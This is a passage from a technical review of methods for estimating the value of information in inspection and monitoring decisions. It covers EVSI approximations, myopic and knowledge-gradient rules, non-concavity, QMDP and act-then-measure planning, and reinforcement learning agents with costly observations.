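Li, Jalal and Heath (2024), in *Estimating the EVSI with Gaussian Approximations and Spline-Based Series Methods*, compared regression and the Gaussian approximation with near-exact answers. Both were accurate when the net benefit was a linear function of the uncertain quantity. When it was a square or a fourth power, the Gaussian approximation greatly overestimated the value, even though the quantity was normally distributed. The approximation uses only the posterior mean and leaves out the uncertainty that remains after the study. Regression also overestimated the value in the two most curved cases, even with 100,000 simulated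 pairs. With a correction for the remaining uncertainty, the Gaussian method agreed with the near-exact answers in all four cases. In a more realistic disease model, the corrected method was less accurate than regression for studies of fewer than 30 patients.

*An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* estimates the value of longer follow-up in an ongoing trial. Eight analyses took 24,808 seconds with nested simulation and 36 seconds with regression. The regression estimates were higher in all eight cases, but by less than 2%. The two methods had similar standard errors, so regression was roughly 700 times faster at similar precision.

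Hironaka and colleagues also compared how much computation multilevel Monte Carlo and a nested estimator needed to reach the same precision. For three hypothetical medical studies, multilevel Monte Carlo needed 52, 35 and 118 times less, and the difference would grow if greater precision were required. They did not compare multilevel Monte Carlo with regression.

Heath and colleagues ran the widest comparison, with these computing times in minutes:

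| Example | Nested | Regression | Importance weighting | Gaussian | Moment matching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemotherapy | 60,480 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Chronic pain | 223,200 | 12 | 86 | 22 | 2.5 |
| Colorectal cancer | not feasible | 27 | 91 | 7.2 | 492 |

All four fast methods came close to the nested estimates in the first two examples. For chemotherapy, only the 95% interval for moment matching contained the nested value, partly because its estimates varied the most. Moment matching was fastest when the cost model was quick to run and slowest for colorectal cancer, where it needed 250,000 runs of a slow model.

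The nested simulation times of 42 and 155 days exaggerate the advantage. Heath and colleagues used 100,000 results with 100,000 draws each to get a reference value, and ran this on a different computer. If time is proportional to the number of runs, the chemotherapy calculation would take about six minutes with a million runs, though it would be much less precise.

Straub estimated the value of measuring a crack once, in year five. Ordinary sampling with 10,000 model runs gave an average of 1,447 over 20 repetitions, with a standard deviation of 264. His method gave 1,443 with a standard deviation of 124 from 1,000 runs. He estimates that it reduces the computation about 50-fold for the same accuracy. With only 100 runs, his method's average rose to 1,586 and its standard deviation to 385, which is too unreliable for most purposes.

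### Why a sequence of decisions is harder

Each further decision needs its own simulation to estimate its lowest expected cost, which adds another level of nesting. With 1,000 draws at every level, one decision takes a million model runs, two take a billion and ten take $10^{33}$.

Convergence also slows with each added decision, because each adds a level of nesting. For $D$ levels, Rainforth and colleagues prove that the mean squared error falls at least as fast as $T^{-1/(D+1)}$, where $T$ is the total number of runs, if the analyst divides the runs well among the levels. To be sure of cutting the typical error to a tenth at this rate, the analyst needs 10,000 times as many runs with one decision, a million times as many with two, and 100 million times as many with three. They also prove a faster rate for smooth functions, but that result does not cover the minimum of several costs, which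 has kinks.

The direction of the bias is also harder to predict. With one decision, the cost of acting without the inspection is easy to estimate accurately, so nearly all the bias is in the estimated cost of acting with it. In a sequence, both costs include later choices between noisy estimates, so the estimates of both tend to be too low. The estimated step value, which is the difference between them, may be too high or too low.

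Straub avoids the nesting by having the agent choose all its remaining actions at each date as if no more readings would arrive, then choose again when they do. This underestimates the value of information because it ignores the benefit of postponing an action until a later reading is available. Analysts can also choose the inspection and repair rule in advance and use simulation only to tune it. Some planning programs use simulation to explore a limited set of futures.

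### Regression backwards through the periods

Regression can also remove the nesting between periods. Francis Longstaff and Eduardo Schwartz popularised this approach in 2001 for pricing financial options that the holder may exercise early. For an inspection problem, the computer works as follows:

1. Simulate several thousand histories of the machine, with varied inspections and actions, and update the belief by Bayes' rule along each one.
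2. In the last period, fit the cost of each choice as a function of the belief, and take the lowest fitted cost as the value function.
3. In the period before, add each history's immediate cost to the discounted fitted value at its next belief. Fit these sums for each choice, and again take the lowest.
4. Continue back to the first period.

The fitted value function replaces a new simulation of everything that might follow, so the work grows in proportion to the number of periods. For example, 10,000 histories of 120 months require 1.2 million simulated months.

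The price is an error from each fit, which the computer carries into all earlier periods. If every fit is wrong by at most $\delta$, the total error after $n$ periods is at most

$$\delta\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}).$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, this is about $8\delta$ after ten periods and never more than $20\delta$. Choosing the lowest of several noisy fits also biases the estimated cost downward.

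A poor fit can cause errors even without sampling noise, as in the example of the two-period machine. If the analyst fits a single straight line to its three-piece value function in period two, using beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first inspection appears to be worth 7.0 instead of 7.8. A more flexible curve would reduce this error but would need more histories to limit sampling noise. Fitting becomes harder as the number of states grows, because the belief becomes a longer list of probabilities and the analyst has to choose a summary of it.

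The value of information is a difference between two costs, so small errors in those costs can also cause a proportionally large error in the value. For the port deck that Andriotis and colleagues analysed, a 1% error in each cost could have moved the estimated value of monitoring from 7% of the life-cycle cost to anywhere between about 5% and 9%.

The analyst can check the fitted functions by using them only to choose inspections and actions, and simulating the resulting policy on new histories. The average cost of these histories is an unbiased estimate of that policy's cost, which cannot be lower than the cost of an optimal policy. If the analyst knows the exact cost without inspections, subtracting the simulated cost from it gives a life-cycle value that is on average no higher than the true one. If the cost without inspections also comes from an approximate policy, the estimated value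 can be too high or too low.

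## Looking only one measurement ahead

The exact calculation grows so fast because the agent must plan every later inspection before it can value the current one. The one-step rule avoids this by valuing each measurement as if it were the last. The agent takes the measurement with the highest net value, updates its belief and applies the rule again, until no measurement has a positive net value. Many papers call the rule myopic or greedy. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2027) cites Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 work on how a program should decide which computations to do before it acts as a source for the one-step assumption.

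### Two ways of looking ahead too little

With $V_n^{\text{def}}$ as the value function without paid inspections, the one-step value of inspection $e$ when $n$ periods are left is

$$V_n^{\text{def}}(b)-\sum_o\Pr(o\mid b,e)\,V_n^{\text{def}}(b^{o}).$$

This formula leaves out later measurements but includes later costs. Some agents also ignore later costs by using the single-decision value, which replaces $V_n^{\text{def}}$ with $L$. We call this the present-period rule. Papers often call both rules greedy, although they fail for different reasons.

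In the two-period machine, the first inspection is worth 2 under the present-period rule, so the agent does not pay 3 for it, buys the second inspection instead and ends with a cost of 21.8. Under the one-step rule, the first inspection is worth 8.4, so the agent buys it and reaches the optimal cost of 17.0.

The one-step rule can still lead to a bad purchase. Suppose the first inspection costs 8 and the second still costs 3. The one-step value of 8.4 exceeds the price, so the agent buys the first inspection and ends with a total cost of 22.0. Waiting for the cheaper second inspection would have reduced the total to 21.8. The one-step value is too high here because the second inspection can partly replace the first. When measurements are useful mainly in combination, the one-step value is too low, and this error can be much larger.

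The rule is attractive because it needs little computation. For a single decision, the agent needs only one preposterior analysis per inspection. When there are later periods, the agent also needs $V_n^{\text{def}}$, but without later inspections or free signals, the belief depends only on the actions, so the tree of possible futures doesn't branch on results.

Looking one measurement ahead also greatly reduces computation when an engineer has to choose a whole set of sensors. Malings and Pozzi, in *Submodularity issues in value-of-information-based sensor placement*, consider placing ten sensors among 100 locations. There are more than 17 trillion possible sets to evaluate, but adding the best remaining sensor at each step takes only about 1,000 evaluations.

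### The knowledge gradient

Researchers who study how to choose the best of several options have their own name for the one-step value, the knowledge gradient. The options might be repair methods with uncertain costs, which the agent can try out before settling on one. If $m_a$ is the present expected cost of option $a$ and $m_a'$ is its expected cost after the trial, the knowledge gradient is

$$\min_a m_a-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min_a m_a'\bigr].$$

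Tuisov shows that this equals the one-step value when only the quality of the final choice matters, and credits the criterion to Frazier, Powell and Dayanik (2008).

With normally distributed beliefs and independent options, there is a simple formula. Let $g$ be the gap between the expected cost of the option on trial and that of the best alternative, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the change that the trial will make to the first of these. The knowledge gradient is

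$$\sigma\,\phi(g/\sigma)-g\,\Phi(-g/\sigma),$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=2$, a trial is worth 0.80 if the two options have equal expected costs, 0.17 if the gap is 2, and less than 0.001 if it is 6. The value falls so quickly because the trial matters only if it reverses the ranking.

### When one test is worthless and two are not

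The single-decision machine from earlier still has a 0.2 chance of damage, a failure cost of 100 and a repair cost of 30. The agent now has only a weak test, with a detection probability of 0.6 and a false-alarm probability of 0.4, but may repeat it before acting. The errors are assumed to be independent.

An alarm raises the chance of damage to 0.27, which is below the 0.3 that would justify a repair, so one test never changes the action and is worth nothing. Two alarms raise the chance to 0.36, and the agent then repairs for 30 instead of facing an expected cost of 36. Two alarms have a probability of 0.2, so a pair of tests is worth $0.2\times6=1.2$.

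If each test costs 0.4, the pair costs 0.8 and has a net value of 0.4. The agent can do better by running the second test only after an alarm, because a clear first result already determines the choice. The second test is then needed only 44% of the time, so the expected cost falls to $0.4\times1.44=0.576$ and the net value rises to 0.624. An agent following the one-step rule never runs the first test, because that test costs 0.4 and has a one-step value of zero.

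The loss grows if more tests are allowed. With no limit on the number of tests, the best plan is to test until alarms outnumber clear results by six or clear results outnumber alarms by three. This plan takes about 13 tests on average. Its net value is 3.3, all of which the one-step rule misses.

The value of a fixed number of tests does not grow smoothly either:

| Tests taken before acting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
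|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Value of all the tests | 0 | 1.20 | 1.49 | 2.35 | 2.63 | 3.32 |
| Added by the last test | 0 | 1.20 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

The agent should repair only if alarms outnumber non-alarms by at least two. An odd number of tests cannot produce a difference of exactly two, so the even-numbered tests add more value.

In 1984, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave a general version of this result, showing that the first small amount of information has zero marginal value (Chade and Schlee, 2000, *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*). Unless the information is useless in any amount, its marginal value must therefore rise over some range, so the value of information is not concave in its quantity. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) gives the intuition. With a finite number of actions, each is best over a region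 of beliefs, and weak information usually leaves the belief inside the region where it started.

We can see this in the machine example by varying the accuracy of a single test. If the test is right with probability $d$ whatever the state, its value at a belief of 0.2 is zero up to $d=0.63$ and $38d-24$ above that. At the tie, a belief of 0.3, the value is $42d-21$, which rises as soon as the test is better than a coin toss. So the flat stretch depends on the starting belief, and it also depends on the model. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2002) points out that Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many states and results, and gives more general conditions under which the non-concavity appears.

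Non-concavity also affects how an agent should divide a budget. Frazier and Powell (2010) find in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* that when many options look identical, ignoring some of them is often better than measuring all of them equally. For example, if an agent can use the weak test twice on two identical machines, testing each machine once is worth nothing, while testing one of them twice is worth 1.2. To guarantee diminishing returns, an analyst has to restrict the decision problem, as Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013) do in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*.

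Different measurements can reinforce each other in the same way. In an example from Malings and Pozzi, an engineer may need to know both the size and the position of a crack to choose a repair. They use three sensors to show how choosing one at a time can fail. Sensor A is worth 3 alone, and B and C are worth 2 each. A with either of the others is worth 4, but B and C together are worth 10. An agent that adds one sensor at a time starts with A and ends with a pair worth 4. Starting with all three and removing the least useful would find the better pair in this case, but that method has no general guarantee either.

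### A case where the cost ratio has no limit

*Monitoring State Transitions in Markovian Systems with Sampling Cost* (Saurav, Shroff and Liang, October 2025) studies an agent that tracks a changing state. In each period the agent either queries the state, which reveals it exactly but has a cost, or predicts it and incurs a cost for any error. Under the paper's greedy policy, which is the present-period rule, the agent queries only when the expected error cost in that period is at least the cost of a query.

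A greedy agent, which looks only one measurement ahead, can do badly. In one example, a process with three states starts in state 1, moves to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and then stays there forever. A wrong prediction costs 1, and so does a query. An agent that has not queried has a half chance of being wrong, so its expected error cost is 0.5 in every period. This is less than the cost of a query, so the greedy agent never queries. The optimal agent queries once, in the first period, and predicts correctly from then on.

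Over $T$ periods the greedy agent's expected cost is $T/2$ and the optimal agent's is 1, so the ratio grows without limit as $T$ increases. Discounting limits the ratio. With $\gamma=0.95$, the costs are 10 and 1. The one-step rule would avoid the loss because it counts the errors that the first query prevents in later periods. A similar problem in maintenance would be a permanent hidden defect, such as a bad batch of steel, where one test can improve decisions for the rest of a structure's life.

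Saurav and colleagues also derived the optimal policy. Under this policy, the agent waits after each query for a number of periods determined by the state it saw, then queries again. They compared this with the greedy policy on a chain of five states, where the cost of an error was the distance between the predicted and true states. To prevent the failure above, they made the greedy agent query at least once every ten periods.

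The greedy and optimal policies performed almost identically when the query price was very low or very high, because both agents queried often at low prices and hardly at all at high ones. The optimal policy did better than the greedy one at prices between about 1.25 and 1.5. At a price of 1.4, even querying at some fixed intervals beat the greedy policy.

On randomly generated chains, the greedy policy came close to the optimum. Saurav and colleagues suggest that this is because the future is about equally uncertain from every state when all the transition probabilities come from the same distribution. The optimal policy improves most on the greedy one when some states make the future much more predictable than others. Their evidence that the greedy policy is near-optimal comes from these simulations, not from a theorem, and a deteriorating machine differs from a random chain because a sound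 machine usually stays sound and damage lasts until someone repairs it.

### Guarantees from diminishing returns

A one-step rule does have a guarantee if each test becomes less useful as the agent learns more. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, make this condition exact for an agent that chooses each test after seeing earlier results. Let $h$ be the record of tests and results so far, and let $\Delta(e\mid h)$ be the expected gain from adding test $e$. The objective is adaptive submodular if

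$$\Delta(e\mid h)\ge\Delta(e\mid h')$$

for every test $e$ not yet taken and every record $h'$ that contains all of $h$ and possibly more. They also require that no test has a negative expected gain.

Under these conditions, an agent that always picks the test with the largest expected gain achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the gain of the best adaptive plan with the same number of tests, where $e \approx 2.718$. This is because adding the best plan's $k$ tests to the agent's own would close the whole gap in gain between the two. With diminishing returns, none of those $k$ tests can add more than the best single test available now, so that test closes at least $1/k$ of the gap. After $k$ such steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original, which is always below 37%. If the agent may take twice as many tests as the best plan, the guarantee rises to 86%.

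The guarantee applies to the gain, so in a cost problem it limits the share of the possible saving that the agent can lose. If the best plan lowers an expected cost of 20 to 10, the greedy agent's expected cost is at most 13.7.

Golovin and Krause's main example is placing sensors to cover as much area as possible when each sensor may fail on installation. A new sensor adds less when working sensors already cover part of its area, so the condition holds. The condition also saves computation, because an old estimate of a sensor's gain is an upper bound on its present gain. The agent can therefore skip any sensor whose old estimate is below the best new one. On sensor data, this reduced the number of evaluations by a factor of roughly 3.5 to 7 for temperature and 30 to 38 for traffic.

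Decision value often lacks diminishing returns. The weak test has an expected gain of zero at the start but 2.7 after one alarm, because a second alarm would then lead to a repair. Krause and Guestrin prove that diminishing returns can fail even when tests err independently given the state. They explain that an agent may need several observations before changing its action.

The same thing happens with accurate tests. At a belief of 0.2, the accurate 0.9/0.1 inspection is worth 10.2. An alarm from the weak test raises the belief to 0.27 and the value of the accurate inspection to 15.0. Any result that moves the belief towards a tie between actions can make the next test more valuable. Golovin and Krause also say that their framework does not directly cover choices that change the hidden state, which repairs do.

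One response is to replace decision value with an objective that has diminishing returns. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) reports that choosing tests greedily by decision value or information gain can work poorly when tests are noisy. It proposes grouping the possible states by the decision they call for and linking every pair of states in different groups. A test cuts a link when it rules out one of the two states, and the agent picks the test with the greatest expected weight of cut links. The expected cost of testing is provably competitive with that of the best plan. But the method aims to identify the state's group, so an owner could pay for tests even when choosing the wrong group would cost little. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) deals with noise that makes certainty impossible, and shows that a greedy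 policy can do arbitrarily badly if tests are worth far more together than separately.

### Greedy and optimal plans on real data

Krause and Guestrin used the exact method for chains, described earlier, to measure how much a greedy choice loses on real data. Their first test used temperatures recorded hourly for 19 days by sensors in a Berkeley research laboratory. The task was to choose when to take readings during the day so as to leave the least uncertainty about the temperature at all 24 hours.

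When the budget covered fewer than about half the hours, the best fixed set of readings reduced expected uncertainty by several percent more than either greedily chosen or evenly spaced readings. With larger budgets, the greedy set was almost identical to the best fixed set. A plan that chose each reading after seeing the earlier ones did better than the best fixed set, and its advantage seemed to grow with the budget.

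In their second experiment, they asked experts about individual positions in DNA sequences to locate the edges of certain regions. With six questions, the optimal plan had a 25% lower classification error than the greedy one. However, both methods chose questions to increase the margin between the most likely label and the next, a measure of confidence, and they scored about the same on it. The lower error is therefore weaker evidence against greedy optimisation than it appears.

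The two experiments show that greedy choices can reduce uncertainty over time nearly as well as optimal ones. Neither experiment measured savings from better decisions, and the agent could not change the state in either. They also did not test the weak inspection, where the one-step rule stops before making any inspections.

### Looking a few steps further

The obvious fix is to look two or three measurements ahead. With the weak test, an agent that looks two tests ahead finds the plan worth 0.624. But the computation grows quickly with depth. With ten possible tests and three results each, looking one step ahead requires computing 30 posteriors, a second step adds about 900, and a third adds about 27,000. A fixed depth can also be too short. If a repair cost 40 instead of 30, two alarms would not justify it, and the agent would have to look three tests ahead to find any value in testing.

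Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, look several measurements ahead but consider only repeated measurements of a single item. For each item that the agent could measure, they calculate the net value of measuring it once, twice and so on up to the budget, and call the highest of these the item's blinkered value. The agent measures the item with the highest blinkered value once, then recalculates. The computation increases over that of the one-step rule only in proportion to the budget, provided that a few numbers can summarise repeated readings.

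With a budget of two weak tests, the blinkered value of the first is 0.4, so the agent buys it. It buys the second after an alarm and stops after a clear result. This is the best plan for two tests, with a net value of 0.624.

Tolpin and Shimony simulated choices between items of uncertain value and measured how far each method fell short of picking the best item, including the cost of measuring. With two items and five measurements, the one-step rule's average shortfall was 0.15 larger than the blinkered rule's, on a scale where the difference could not exceed 0.5. With four items and ten measurements, it was 0.27 larger. With five items and the most accurate, cheapest measurements, however, the blinkered rule's shortfall was 0.15 larger. Searching all possible sets of measurements improved the results only marginally further and took exponential computation.

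Their guarantee is much weaker than these results. If measurements are free and those of different items do not reinforce each other, the blinkered rule achieves at least $1/n$ of the best possible value with $n$ items. The rule also works less well when items are strongly related. In their simulations, as the dependence grew, a method that considered measuring several items once each eventually did better. For a bridge whose welds share a hidden material fault, an agent might therefore have to consider tests of several welds together.

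### When to recompute the value

Even a one-step value takes time to compute, and with thousands of possible measurements, the computing can take longer than the measuring. Russell and Wefald treated computation as another action that takes time. The agent should carry out a computation only if it expects the improvement in its choice to outweigh the time spent.

Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, apply this idea to estimates of the value of information. After each measurement, the other estimates become slightly out of date. The agent treats the true value of each measurement as normally distributed around its old estimate, with a variance that grows after every purchase and returns to zero when the agent recomputes the value. The net benefit of recomputing is

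$$\sigma\,\phi(g/\sigma)-g\,\Phi(-g/\sigma)-c,$$

where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about the old estimate, $g$ is the gap between its net value and that of the best alternative, and $c$ is the cost of the computation. This is the knowledge-gradient formula with a price subtracted, because recomputing helps only if it changes which measurement the agent buys next. If $\sigma$ is 2, recomputing a value that is 2 below the leader's is worth 0.17, while recomputing one that is 6 below is worth almost nothing.

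The method was tested on finding the peak of a standard mathematical test function and on choosing settings for a classifier, with 100 runs of each experiment. It cut computing time substantially and reduced the quality of the final choice only slightly. Even when the agent recomputed only a small fraction of the values, it did better than an agent that chose the same number of measurements at random.

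The method assumes that values change gradually as results come in. But for the weak test, a single alarm raises the value of another test from zero to 2.7. An agent that expected only small changes might keep the old estimate of zero and stop testing.

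## Assuming the state will be known after the next step

The one-step rule values an inspection as if no other could follow it. The opposite shortcut assumes that from the next period on, the agent will see the state for free. This is false wherever inspections cost money, but it makes the value of future decisions easy to calculate, because an agent that always sees the state doesn't need to track a belief about it.

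### Solving the visible problem first

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced the standard version, QMDP. The agent first solves the problem in which the state is always visible. If $M_n(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from state $s$ with $n$ periods left, and $M_0=0$, then

$$Q_n(s,a)=C(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'\in S}T(s'\mid s,a)\,M_{n-1}(s'),\qquad M_n(s)=\min_{a\in A}Q_n(s,a).$$

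The agent can't see the present state, so it averages these costs over its belief and picks the action with the lowest average, $\min_a\sum_s b(s)\,Q_n(s,a)$.

In the two-period machine, an agent that can see the state in period two pays 30 if the machine is damaged and nothing if it is sound. Running the machine today therefore costs a total of 6 if it is sound now and 70 if it is damaged, which averages 18.8 with a 0.2 chance of damage. Repairing it today costs a total of 36 in either state, so the agent runs the machine.

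Ross and colleagues estimate the work per period to be on the order of $|A|\,|S|^2$. For a crack model with 300 combinations of damage and growth rate and four actions, that is about 360,000 multiplications. The total work grows only in proportion to the number of periods, because there is no tree of results. However, it also grows with the square of the number of states, and ten components with three conditions each have 59,049 joint states.

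The calculated cost is never higher than the true cost, because free information cannot raise an optimal agent's expected cost. For the machine, the calculated cost is 18.8, while the true cost for an agent that skips the first inspection is 21.8.

### Why QMDP does not buy information

When the agent acts first and observes afterwards, as in most planning papers, an inspection's result arrives in the next period. Under the QMDP assumption, the agent will see the state then anyway. An inspection therefore adds its price $k(e)$ to the plan without changing any other cost, so the agent never buys one.

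There is an exception when looking takes up a whole period. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) notes that a QMDP agent may then choose to investigate, even though an agent that could see the state never would. It may do so only because investigating postpones a risky choice. The single-decision machine has a 0.2 chance of damage, a failure cost of 100 and a repair cost of 30, so running it costs 20 on average. If the agent can also leave it switched off for a period at a cost of 5, waiting seems to cost only $5+0.2\times30=11$, because the agent assumes that it will see the state next period and repair the machine only if it is damaged. If nothing reveals the state, the agent faces the same choice again and keeps waiting, paying 5 each period.

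*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing which of two equally likely states it is in. It can also wait, which reveals nothing, and the state then switches with probability 0.2. Guessing at once earns 0.5 on average, and waiting cannot improve on that. With a discount factor of 0.95, QMDP values waiting at 0.95. This value falls to 0.76 if the agent is assumed to see each state one period late, and to 0.61 if the delay is two periods. The one-period version is an older method called the fast informed bound.

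An agent can recover some of the value of information by computing its posterior after each possible result and applying the QMDP costs to that posterior. In a simulated maze of 20 rooms with unreliable wall sensors, *Value-Function Approximations* found that this lookahead tended to improve the robot's results, though each decision took longer.

### Choosing the action first and the measurement second

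The act-then-measure method of Krale and colleagues uses QMDP only to choose the action. The agent then decides separately whether to measure, by comparing its costs at the next step with and without the state known. A measurement has a price $k$ and shows the state exactly. If it comes at the start of the period, its measuring value is

$$\mathrm{MV}_n(b)=\min_{a\in A}\sum_{s\in S}b(s)\,Q_n(s,a)-\sum_{s\in S}b(s)\min_{a\in A}Q_n(s,a)-k,$$

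and the agent measures if this is at least zero. The formula is the net value of perfect information for a single decision, with $Q_n$ in place of $C$. It also equals Li and Pozzi's "optimistic" value, minus the price. Krale and colleagues have the agent measure the state that its action leads to, so their version uses the drifted belief $b_a$ and multiplies the first two terms by $\gamma$.

In their example, without discounting, the next state is $s_0$ with probability 0.8 and $s_1$ with probability 0.2, and each state has a different right action. Suppose a wrong action costs 1 and a right one costs nothing. Without measuring, the agent takes the right action for $s_0$, at an expected cost of 0.2. If it measures, it always takes the right action, so the measuring value is $0.2-k$, where $k$ is the cost of measuring. Measuring is therefore worthwhile for $k$ up to 0.2.

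Strictly, Krale and colleagues define the measuring value using the costs the agent will face when it has to keep paying for measurements. Those costs can be intractable to compute for every belief, so the researchers suggest using the visible-state costs $Q_n$ instead.

### How much the method can lose

Krale and colleagues prove that the method's expected cost exceeds the optimum by at most

$$\sum_t\gamma^t k,$$

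the discounted price of measuring in every period. The proof compares the method with an agent that does measure in every period. That agent always sees the state, so the QMDP actions are optimal for it, and its cost is the cost with free information plus the price of all the measurements. No policy can beat the cost with free information. The act-then-measure agent takes the same kind of actions but measures only when it pays to, so it does at least as well as the agent that always measures.

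The bound also holds with the substitute costs $Q_n$. In each period the agent either pays $k$ and chooses the right action, or declines because acting without the information would lose less than $k$ on average. Since $Q_n$ includes the later consequences of a wrong action, adding up these losses gives the whole gap between the agent's cost and the cost with free information.

The loss can come as close to the bound as we like. Suppose the agent must choose permanently between two settings for a machine. The steady setting costs 0.001 per period and needs no attention. The delicate one needs one of two adjustments each period, chosen afresh by chance, and a wrong adjustment costs 1. If the agent could always see which adjustment was right, the delicate setting would cost nothing, so QMDP picks it. A measurement that shows the right adjustment costs 0.4, which is less than the expected cost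 of 0.5 from guessing, so the agent buys one in every period. With $\gamma=0.95$ and an infinite horizon it pays 8 in total, against 0.02 for the steady setting. The bound is also 8, and the loss approaches it as the steady setting's cost falls to zero. (Krale and colleagues' own example has the same structure.)

The method is therefore safe when measurements are cheap compared with the other costs. At a price of 0.1 and the same discount factor, it can lose at most 2, but at a price of 3 the limit is 60, twice the cost of a repair in the two-period machine. It is also safe when the state changes almost predictably from a known start, because the agent then knows nearly as much as it is assumed to know. It is risky when a good action is one that avoids future uncertainty. For instance, an owner might pay slightly more for a coating that leaves cracks visible, but QMDP assigns no value to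 that visibility.

### Errors in both directions

The two-period machine shows what the assumption does to the value of the first inspection:

| Assumption about period two | Cost without the first inspection | Cost with it, before its price | Value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second inspection costs 3 (the true case) | 21.8 | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| Agent sees the state free, at once | 18.8 | 12.0 | 6.8 |
| Agent sees the state free, one period late | 20.4 | 14.0 | 6.4 |

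Assuming that the state will be known for free in period two lowers the estimated cost both with and without the first inspection. It lowers the cost without the inspection more, so the approximation undervalues the inspection by 1.0. The one-period delay makes the cost estimates more accurate but the estimate of the inspection's value less accurate, because the errors in the two costs no longer partly cancel.

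At a price of 3, the underestimate does no harm, because 6.8 still exceeds the price and the agent follows the best plan. If the first inspection cost 7 and the second still cost 3, the agent would skip the first and pay 21.8 in total instead of 21.0.

Krale and colleagues expect their substitute costs to have the opposite effect, causing more measurements than necessary, and this can also happen. Suppose a sound machine has a 0.8 chance of becoming damaged between the periods, and a second inspection costs 10. Damage is so likely by period two that the agent repairs without inspecting, whatever it found in period one. The first inspection therefore helps only in period one and is worth 2.0. If the agent could see the state for free in period two, finding and repairing damage now would also make a second repair slightly less likely, so the inspection appears to be worth 3.2. At a price of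 3, the agent buys it and pays 39 in total instead of 38.

The sign of the error thus depends on whether later information would replace today's inspection or make its result more useful.

### Learning agents that pay to observe

Krale and colleagues tested the method on agents that had to learn the transition probabilities from experience. They compared it with two earlier methods. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) describes the first, AMRL-Q, which learns to predict the next state and relies on its prediction when it does not measure. The second, by Nam, Fleming and Brunskill, explores first, measuring every time, and then runs a general POMDP planner on the learned model.

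In the simpler test, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and the agent can finish or start again for free. Finishing after a failed attempt costs 1. A measurement shows whether the attempt succeeded, and is worth buying up to a price of 0.16. The other test was a four-by-four grid with holes, where each move had a half chance of going two squares instead of one. Failing to reach the goal cost 1 and each measurement 0.05. Converted from rewards, the average costs after training were:

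| Method | Attempts, price 0.05 | Attempts, price 0.10 | Attempts, price 0.20 | Grid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Act-then-measure | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Act-then-measure with extra simulated training | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Explore, then plan | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| AMRL-Q | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Best possible | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.20 | – |

The clearest gain is on the grid, where the act-then-measure agents took nearly three measurements per attempt and the others took none. Each figure is an average over only five training runs, and one entry is below the theoretical minimum, so small differences are weak evidence. Every method reached the goal without measuring when moves on the grid were fully predictable, and nearly always failed when they were highly random.

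AMRL-Q never measures once it has finished learning, for much the same reason as QMDP. It updates its estimates for measuring and not measuring from the same outcome but counts the price only against measuring, so measuring always looks worse. In the simple test, all the methods stopped measuring at some prices where it was still worthwhile, whereas Krale and colleagues had expected overmeasuring. They suggest that small errors in the learned costs may be responsible.

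Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave standard deep-learning agents the same choice. When an agent did not measure, it received its last reading again, marked as out of date. One agent had to balance a pole for 200 steps, with 0.3 deducted from its reward for each measurement. It learned to measure at every other step, which reduced the total deduction from 60 to about 30. It kept to this pattern at every positive deduction tested, because it had no memory beyond the last reading. Agents with a recurrent memory cut their measurements by more than half.

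### Uncertain models, harmful measurements and noisy readings

Krale, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty*, extend act-then-measure to an agent that knows each transition probability only to within a range and plans for the worst case. They found that greater uncertainty about the model can make the agent measure less. If an owner thinks the chance of damage could be anything up to 1, the worst case is certain damage, so a measurement seems to reveal nothing. They therefore choose actions for the worst case but also measure whenever a less pessimistic model makes it worthwhile. In the worst case, the extra measurements add at most $\sum_t\gamma^t k$ to the cost.

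In a simulated drone flight with 39,204 states, their agents did better than earlier act-then-measure agents when measurement costs were left out. When those costs were included, one of the earlier agents, which planned for the worst case as if the state were visible, did slightly better. The extra measurements made no significant difference in that test.

Measuring can also do harm. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) study health apps whose surveys reveal a user's condition but may make the user less responsive later. Their agent learns the long-run value of surveying and of acting as functions of its belief, so it does not need the QMDP assumption. They also prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the experience needed to learn such a problem grows polynomially with its size, whereas for POMDPs in general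 it may grow exponentially.

*Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, by Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), studies problems in which each action has its own probability of revealing the state. Paid measurement is a special case. The agent receives no new information between observations, so it can commit to a sequence of actions until the next observation. For problems with a certain linear structure, their algorithm's average excess cost per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples, the same rate as when the agent always sees the state.

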